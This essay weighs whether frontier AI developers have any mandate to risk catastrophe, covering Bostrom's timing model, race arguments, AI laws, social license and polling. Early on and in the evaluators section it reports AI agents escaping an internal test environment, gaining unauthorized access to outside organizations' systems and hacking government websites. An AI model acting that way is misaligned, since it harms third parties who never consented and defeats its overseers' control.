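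The danger can also start before a release. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model internally to test it, so the testers are already exposed to whatever it can do. He compares the test results to the report on atmospheric ignition by Teller and his colleagues. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". It released the model anyway. CERN commissioned its safety report for one machine, whereas an AI company has to reach such a conclusion again with every new generation of models.

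In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no human directed the individual steps, and that engineers who had noticed unauthorized traffic in May understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. These harms were small compared with extinction, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests and had no chance to refuse. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping the OpenAI incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

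### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The strongest case for accepting a large risk starts with the people who are already dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing.

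His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If successful AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, still above every estimate in the table.

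The 97% compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait until a launch is safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Counting only lives, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, safety research that removed a tenth of it in that year would be enough.

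In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for delay, the best delay is usually short. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system. Launching early is also better if safety progress is very slow, since waiting then gains little. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and when he allows for such caution, the best delays get somewhat longer.

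People now alive also have different interests in the timing. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an early launch more than healthy young people do. This is awkward for the ex ante contractualists, who protected the farmer because her own objection to a serious risk outweighed the physicist's. A dying patient who would lose centuries of life to a delay arguably has a stronger objection to it than a healthy child has to a 10% risk. The child's parents could answer that nobody is entitled to save her own life by exposing a stranger's child to that risk. I think most people would agree with the parents, but comparing individual objections doesn't by itself explain why.

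*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people now alive. The preface to its online version warns that choosing a date all things considered would also require weighing other factors. Bostrom's earlier work implies that even very long delays can be right if future generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction. He says *Optimal Timing* does not by itself support any particular policy.

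The comparison with surgery also implies a need for consent, though Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion. A surgeon has to ask the patient, however good the odds. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would agree. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy.

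Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes the opposite, that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He also describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that would happen anyway. Kent's objection to the asteroid test could also be raised against this argument. Decker's claim about what people would accept is hypothetical consent, which is a poor substitute for asking them, since they are alive and can answer.

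### If someone else will build it anyway

Many people inside the companies don't defend the gamble. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said publicly, in a personal capacity, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Brookhaven couldn't claim that kind of pressure, because no rival was about to make strangelets if it refused. The Los Alamos scientists could while they feared a German bomb, but they went ahead with the test after Germany surrendered, which shows that a project can continue after the race that started it has ended.

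Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence now is that others will build it anyway. In his view the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, probably even for someone entirely selfish, who would be better off waiting for a few more years of safety research. Governments and companies could in principle stop others from building it by agreeing that nobody will do so until researchers understand far better how to do it safely, and by enforcing the agreement. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint.

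Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. One might therefore argue that a company should act as it wishes all the others would. He replies that some developers seem determined to race regardless, so one company's restraint wouldn't make them hold back. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway.

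The race argument needs a second premise, that a company's own entry doesn't make things worse. Suppose rivals would create a 10% risk anyway. A careful company that joins them might lower the risk to 9% by sharing its safety methods, which would mean 80 million fewer expected deaths. Or it might raise the risk to 12% by making everyone hurry, which would mean 160 million more. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like to be.

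The industry's history gives some reason to doubt the optimistic version. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder hoped to be the responsible one, and the result was four competitors. As with the laboratories in the unilateralist's curse, the companies most likely to go ahead are those most confident in their own judgement.

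It is also uncertain whether rivals would continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only its own work, and that Amodei considers strong global agreements unlikely. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. Soon afterwards, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

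But the same paper argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens has no reason to try to build it first, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that think they would probably survive winning it. Häggström adds that China's leaders are unlikely to be more willing than America's to destroy the world.

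Verification is the harder problem. The 1963 test ban covered explosions that either side could detect from a distance, and nobody has a comparable way to check an agreement on AI. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secrecy or to less scrupulous states, and that enforcing a pause might require a powerful apparatus of control. These are reasons to design an agreement carefully. A company that races because it has no alternative should still want an agreement, and Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports this kind of restraint.

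### If nothing goes wrong

A successful collider experiment leaves most people's lives largely unchanged. Häggström expects successful AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks that imposing these changes without clear democratic consent would be unjust even if nobody died. The benefits Bostrom hopes for would be just as disruptive. If people lived for 1,400 years, families, careers and governments would all have to change, and some people would rather keep the world they know.

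The developers' values matter too, because they influence what kind of world AI brings about. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), argues that many influential people in the industry are utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, including that of any AI systems that can feel. It warns that some might risk human extinction to create vast numbers of happy machines. Its evidence is thin, resting largely on personal connections and one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with morally superior AI replacing humanity. But people who reject utilitarianism could reasonably object to its shaping their future even if it never endangered their lives.

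A farmer in Peru would have had little to complain about if RHIC had been proven safe. Proof of safety would also remove her strongest objection to superintelligence, but a few companies would still be deciding how she and everyone else will live.

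## What authority frontier AI developers have been given

No government has given a company permission to build superintelligence, and in most countries no company needs it, because training an AI model is legal unless a law forbids it. Lawmakers have recently added duties to test, publish and report. But when they require reports on a dangerous project, they assume that the project will go ahead. For developers to have a mandate, somebody would also need the power to refuse the project.

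### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting a power of refusal. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect in August 2025. A model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

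The Commission can therefore monitor a risky training run and ban sales of the resulting model, but it has no power to approve or forbid the run. A ban on sales would come too late if the model escaped control during internal testing, as Häggström fears it might. A company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it in Europe would probably avoid the rules altogether. The Act has a democratic basis, because an elected parliament and the national governments passed it, but they represent about 450 million people, or one person in eighteen worldwide.

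### Three American states

California's frontier AI law is unusually important because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Tam reports in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

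All three states monitor developers without deciding whether they may train a model. Each company writes its own framework, so California enforces a limit on risk that the company chose. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it.

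Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance around the world. That may help people elsewhere, but they have no vote in California. The three states together have about 72 million inhabitants, less than 1% of humanity.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to control their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and to have a committee of each company's board oversee the work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and aim for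 a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. It doesn't forbid any training runs, and the companies didn't need its permission to carry them out. Trump called it "morally binding", but breaking a public promise could also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public and is already investigating several developers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as wanting a positive future for "the American people and the world", though only Americans had elected any of them.

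The federal government also tests some models before release. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give agencies access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. If he is right, federal officials can in practice refuse a release, which is more than the accord allows.

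But the public can't tell how they would use that power. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalized the testing rules in August without publishing them, and Conner was still asking in October which models they covered. The federal testing centre had also stopped publishing its safety reports. In América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, former officials say the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear it could soften or suppress their findings.

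### Talks between governments

Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither arrangement provides for approving, banning or inspecting training runs. The two governments rule about a fifth of humanity, but only one won a competitive election. The dialogue could lead to something stronger, as the talks on nuclear testing did. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, which shows that rivals can accept checks.

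The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Under the resolution, the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can warn governments, as it did after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and it can set out options for governments and others to discuss at the dialogue. Neither body can stop a company or require one to answer questions.

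| Instrument | Effect on a risky training run | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Monitors it; the Commission can later keep the model off the European market | About 450 million people, through elected bodies |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Monitor it through reports and, in Illinois, audits from 2028 | About 72 million people |
| US federal testing | Examines models before release; possibly a permit in practice | Americans, through the president |
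| White House accord | Companies monitor themselves | Americans, through the president |
| US–China dialogue | None; governments exchange information | Two governments, one of them elected |
| UN panel and dialogue | None; experts advise and governments discuss | Nearly every government, elected or not |

The bodies that represent the most people have the least power over developers, partly because 193 governments can more easily agree to hold a discussion than to impose a prohibition.

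### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, proposed slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. He called for placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, offering evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

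Outside evaluators can improve disclosure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent evaluation lab, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Conrad Stosz, who works at Transluce and used to lead the federal testing centre, says the term "embedded evaluators" is "a little ambiguous" and asks whether such evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. The companies intend to choose the evaluators and set the terms of the audits themselves.

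Amodei compares his plan with bank supervision, in which officials work inside a bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervision depends on three things his plan leaves out: the bank does not pay the supervisor directly, the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator without these powers can tell the public about a dangerous training run but can't prevent it.

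In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic deserves some credit for slowing down in a race, but it decided on the delay and its length itself, and can end it without asking anyone.

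One critic quoted there, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it, and that large companies could use such rules to keep out smaller rivals. These are good reasons to give the regulator a narrow power and let courts review its decisions, but not to leave the same power with the companies.

### OpenAI's capability limits

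OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 went further in principle. It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if researchers solve the alignment problem, because something far beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

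The proposal would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub> are the probabilities that a model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>))<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower score. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text. But it doesn't measure danger directly, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what later training has taught them to do. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations too, and admits that applying the standards will require judgement.

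OpenAI writes that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". This largely concedes Carlsmith's point that a private company shouldn't make such a decision. But OpenAI doesn't name a body that could answer for society, a procedure for asking, or anyone to whom a developer would have to show its safeguards. It also doesn't promise to stop at the first threshold until it has an answer. It addresses its request mainly to other developers, asking them to adopt common standards so that no company loses its position by being cautious.

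### Asking the public

Developers have asked the public about a different question, how their chatbots should behave. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods, such as online deliberation, for setting rules for AI systems. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules, and chose which differences to act on.

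Anthropic's 2023 experiment gave participants somewhat more influence. With the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a small model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with its existing constitution. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on the existing constitution and was about as good at language and mathematics.

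Participants could shape what one experimental model learned. They couldn't decide what went into a product, though Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the exercise. Anthropic didn't ask them whether to build more powerful models, how fast to proceed or what risk of catastrophe to accept. By helping to write a rule against biased answers, they didn't agree to a risk of extinction. All the participants were Americans, so even a binding vote would have left out most of the people at risk.

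Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that better procedures of this kind would not be enough. He uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is exercised rightfully, but his argument also applies to the right to decide. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such a body can make individual decisions less arbitrary, but it can't show why Meta should have so much power over public speech. He thinks public authorization has to come from institutions that a political community already recognizes, through binding law and channels for challenging the rules.

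### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who, inside or outside a company, can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running. They exclude anyone who can only recommend stopping. They found that executives and boards have this power, but found no developer that has described anyone outside the company who does. The European Commission can block a model later, when it reaches the market, and American officials may be able to do so under rules they have not published.

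Refusal also has to come in time. OpenAI took about two months to understand the unauthorized traffic its engineers had noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want each company to name a person responsible for every important decision, and to let an outside supervisor halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. The companies would all contribute to a fund that pays the supervisors. They note that American banks supervised one another by contract before the law took over.

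A contract of this kind would be a real improvement because it would let an outsider say no. But it would still be an agreement among the companies, and the supervisor might not use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not take the strongest action available to it before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Developers disclose more about risk than the governments that tested nuclear weapons did, since their own staff publicly give alarming estimates and California makes them publish safety frameworks. But the public lacks a reliable account of the evidence behind those estimates, especially now that the federal centre keeps its findings private. Accountability is weaker. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic alone has signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, by one estimate that Rosenbacke and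 colleagues cite. Voters can remove the politicians who supervise the companies, but only in the places where those politicians hold office.

### Bills that would add a refusal

Congress is considering several bills that would give the government clear power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development, as it would let the federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

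Other bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a proposal from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would review models before deployment, but a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, developers could not work on advanced AI at all until a new federal department gave them credentials, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Only a rule like this requires a public body to decide before the risk begins.

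The midterm elections of November 2026 gave these bills a better chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That is closer than before to the election on AI risk that Häggström asked for. But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity costs. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

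## Social license to operate for frontier AI

A social license to operate is the continuing acceptance of an organization's activity by the public or a community, beyond what the law requires. A company without one can have every legal permit it needs and still be unable to work, because local people block the road to its site or persuade politicians to close it. Few laws would let anyone stop an AI developer, so several writers have asked whether developers need a social license and how they could get one.

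### How mining companies came to use the term

In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney describes introducing the term at a World Bank conference in March 1997, when he was an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. The year before, waste from a mine the company part-owned in the Philippines had poured into a river and buried a village. According to Breakey's *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023), Cooney reasoned that people living near mines in developing countries, sometimes with help from international campaigners, could now disrupt a mine that their government had approved, so a sensible company needed their acceptance too. Cooney was giving advice about business risk, and people only later treated a social license as a moral requirement.

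Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that Cooney didn't coin the phrase. A Shell director had used it in a speech in June 1996, as if his audience already knew it. The 1995 report of a British inquiry into the future of companies used "licence to operate" 14 times without defining it. In the late 1990s, managers at a Canadian forestry company looked for a definition of the social license but, one of them recalled, "could not find one, so we made one up". They defined it as meeting social expectations beyond the law.

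Opponents of industry then adopted the term. Twenty years after Cooney's speech, politicians and environmentalists regularly used it against pipelines, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*. Cooney notes that many people now assume it came from campaigners.

### Four levels of acceptance

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, divided the social license into levels in a 2011 model. A community withholds or withdraws the license if it regards a project as illegitimate. If the company respects local law and custom, people may accept the project, though they may do little more than tolerate it. If they also find the company credible because it keeps its promises, they may approve of the project. At the highest level, they trust the company so fully that they see the project as partly their own.

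Boutilier and Thomson's *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* describes an attempt to measure these levels at a mine in Bolivia. Representatives of local groups rated their agreement with about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. Their total scores matched what they said about the mine in their own words, which suggests the survey measured something real. But the statements meant to capture each level didn't fit the model, in which every level builds on the one below. After further studies in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico, Boutilier and Thomson cut the list to 15 statements. These fell into four groups that did build on one another, though they had to change the model to match. Boutilier's *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (2017) shortens the list to 12.

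A single score for social license can hide a serious conflict. If half of a village rates a mine at 5 and the other half, perhaps those living downstream of the waste, rates it at 1, the average is 3, the same as in a village where nobody cares either way. Vanclay thinks nobody should measure a social license, because it is only a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing.

The scale also assumes that people know about the project. A farmer in Peru who has never heard of a particle collider or a training run has no place on it, since she has neither accepted nor refused the project.

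### A license nobody signs

Unlike a government permit, a social license has no issuer, no date and no conditions that a company must keep to avoid losing it. Breakey lists the questions this leaves open, such as whether the license comes from local residents or from campaigners abroad, how many of them must agree, and what a government should do when they withdraw it. Jobless families may want a mine that anglers oppose, and the term doesn't help anyone choose between them.

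This vagueness is useful to companies. Breakey describes firms that hold one public meeting, mention a certificate and declare that they have a social license. Others ask only how much misconduct the public will tolerate before it protests, so they need only avoid conspicuously losing acceptance, not gain it. Protest shows that a company has no license, but Vanclay rejects inferring acceptance from silence, which is an old problem with tacit consent.

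Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, see social license as the industry's response to opposition and a way to keep mining viable. They grant that it made companies more aware of social problems. But they think it offered neither a shared plan for development nor a way to regain the trust of communities that mining had harmed, because companies were still mainly defending themselves against risk.

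A 2008 commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* reports that companies, when pressed, are rarely willing to say that a social license means consent. Consent would require them to get agreement before starting work and to give people information and time to think. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim, to free, prior and informed consent, which comes from human rights law rather than the mining industry.

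Other critics worry about the power the term gives to communities. *The Normativity of Social Licence* (Dare 2023) argues that acceptance by the people affected is one consideration among several and can't settle whether a practice ought to go ahead. Residents may be misinformed or selfish, and Breakey adds that investors have a fair claim to rules that don't change with the public mood. New industries may also suffer more than old ones because people are not yet used to them. Yet Breakey thinks a social license matters most when the regulator has become too close to the company, since communities may then have no other way to make a government consider their complaint.

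### The English health records scheme

England's care.data scheme failed even though Parliament had given it a legal basis. In 2013 NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, planned to copy patients' records from family doctors into a national database and link them with hospital records. Researchers and other organizations, including companies, could then apply to use the data. A 2012 law let officials require doctors to hand over the records without asking patients for consent, although ministers promised that anyone could opt out.

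In January 2014 NHS England sent every household in England a leaflet about care.data, its scheme for sharing patient records. The leaflet didn't name the scheme or include an opt-out form, and fewer than a third of people in a BBC poll remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an earlier NHS body had sold hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, which used them to help insurers set prices. NHS England postponed the scheme that February and abandoned it in 2016, after more than a million people had opted out.

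Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015 that care.data, England's scheme for sharing patients' medical records, had legal authority but no social license. On their account, people generally support medical research that uses patients' records, as long as it serves the public good and doesn't exploit them. Officials assumed that support also covered commercial uses that patients had never had in mind. Onora O'Neill's point that people consent to an action under a description explains much of the anger, because sharing records with one's doctors is a different action from selling them to insurers.

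Each patient could withdraw her own records without stopping anyone else from taking part, an option that people facing a global risk lack. The scheme became hard to defend because enough patients withdrew and doctors objected too.

### Who uses the idea for AI

Most people who apply the term "social license" to AI are not talking about extinction. In January 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Davos that the industry would lose the "social permission" to use so much energy unless AI improved things like health and education. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* warns AI companies against repeating the history of social media, in which rapid deployment led to a backlash and reduced companies' social license.

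Some companies treat public acceptance as a matter of persuasion. TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'* quotes Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's public policy work, as saying that the industry must do a much better job of explaining why AI will be good for people and their families. The Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint adds that OpenAI bought TBPN, a podcast known for its enthusiasm about technology, and put it under Lehane. Public acceptance is weaker evidence that a company deserves it if the company's advertising produced it. Lehane could fairly answer that opponents of AI also try to persuade people.

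In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that developers' social license is already under strain and will remain so as long as a few companies decide what values AI models have. He proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by developers, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal testing centre would report on how models trained under each constitution behaved, and would call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

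No developer would have to use the council's constitutions, but only models that followed one could win federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to give up that business, and thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard. This would give the council more influence than Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations gave their participants. He also draws a lesson from Facebook, which once let its users vote on its policies. Fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users took part in the last vote, in 2012. Most opposed the company's changes, but Facebook went ahead with them because the result was binding only if 30% of users voted. A paid panel drawn by lot does not depend on voter turnout.

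Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals would still apply, because the council would choose among documents that other people had written. The testing centre, whose findings the White House now keeps private, would control much of what council members learned. More seriously, the council would decide how a model should behave but not whether a company should build it. A developer whose model followed an approved constitution in every test could still train a far more dangerous successor.

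In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose that panels drawn by lot work through sealed test cases, and that officials favour models that reach similar conclusions to the panels for similar reasons. They admit that this would reward a model for sharing the public's mistakes, and that on issues like abortion there is no single public view to match. The panels would also have no say over whether to build the models.

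Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation. It concedes that unrepresentative participants would limit the result's legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. That defence works for rules people can amend, but if a deliberation that left out most of the world approved a risk that then killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct it.

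### What the public says

Pollsters have asked about AI in many ways, and the answers depend partly on the question.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% expected it to be positive |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
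| Pew, January–April 2025 | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
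| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | American adults | Whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives | 55% said more harm |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on advanced AI, so their results warrant extra caution. The institute's 64% also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe, and these two groups may want very different laws. Gallup's question pairs AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

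Opinion of AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 25-country survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. An opinion piece in IPS Journal suggests that trust in government explains part of the difference. It cites an Edelman survey in which at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. If so, many people who welcome AI do so because they assume somebody will control it.

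Peru was one of the 32 countries, but the farmer was probably not among the respondents, because Ipsos polls online and warns that its respondents in countries like Peru are more urban and better educated than the general population.

Sampling error is the least of the problems. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which for 64% of 2,000 people is about 2 percentage points. The larger difficulty is that a poll records what people say when a stranger asks them about something they may never have considered. They don't hear the arguments first, as members of a citizens' assembly do, and nothing follows from their answer. Someone who tells Pew that she is excited about AI hasn't agreed to a 10% chance of dying, because nobody mentioned it.

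Polls are better evidence against a claim of public acceptance than for one. If a developer says it has public support, a survey in which most people expect harm is a good reason to doubt that. But if 80% of people said they supported superintelligence, the other 20% would still have refused, and survey answers don't give a company permission. At most, such a result would suggest that a proper vote might succeed.

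### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and others signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people have since signed.

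The main difference from a social license is that under the statement a developer may not start until people have agreed, whereas a mining company may carry on until somebody protests. The statement's two conditions divide the work between scientists and the public, much as Rees proposed for physics experiments. Requiring both would protect people against a clever advertising campaign, since public buy-in alone wouldn't lift the ban.

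The statement does not specify who counts as the public, how much support counts as strong, or who would decide that the conditions had been met. These omissions probably helped attract signatories who agree on little else, but a law would have to settle all three questions. Requiring only one country's approval would let Americans accept the risk for everyone, while requiring every country's approval would let any government block the technology permanently.

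Scientists and the public may also disagree for a long time. IPS Journal reports that about 88% of scientists in one American survey considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 27% by 2020. A rule like the statement's would have kept such food off the market. People who think superintelligence could cure most diseases would call keeping it off the market a disaster for people who are dying. The signatories can reply that a wrongly banned crop can be approved later, but nobody could reverse a fatal release of superintelligence.

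### Whether using a chatbot counts as acceptance

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A defender of the company could say that freely choosing to use the product is more convincing evidence of acceptance than any answer to a pollster.

Using ChatGPT shows that people find it useful, but it doesn't mean they agree to its successors. Even Hubinger, who fears that AI may kill everyone, thinks the risk from current models is low. If a user cancels her account, she loses a helpful tool and her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe stays about the same, so it makes sense to keep the account even if she thinks OpenAI should stop.

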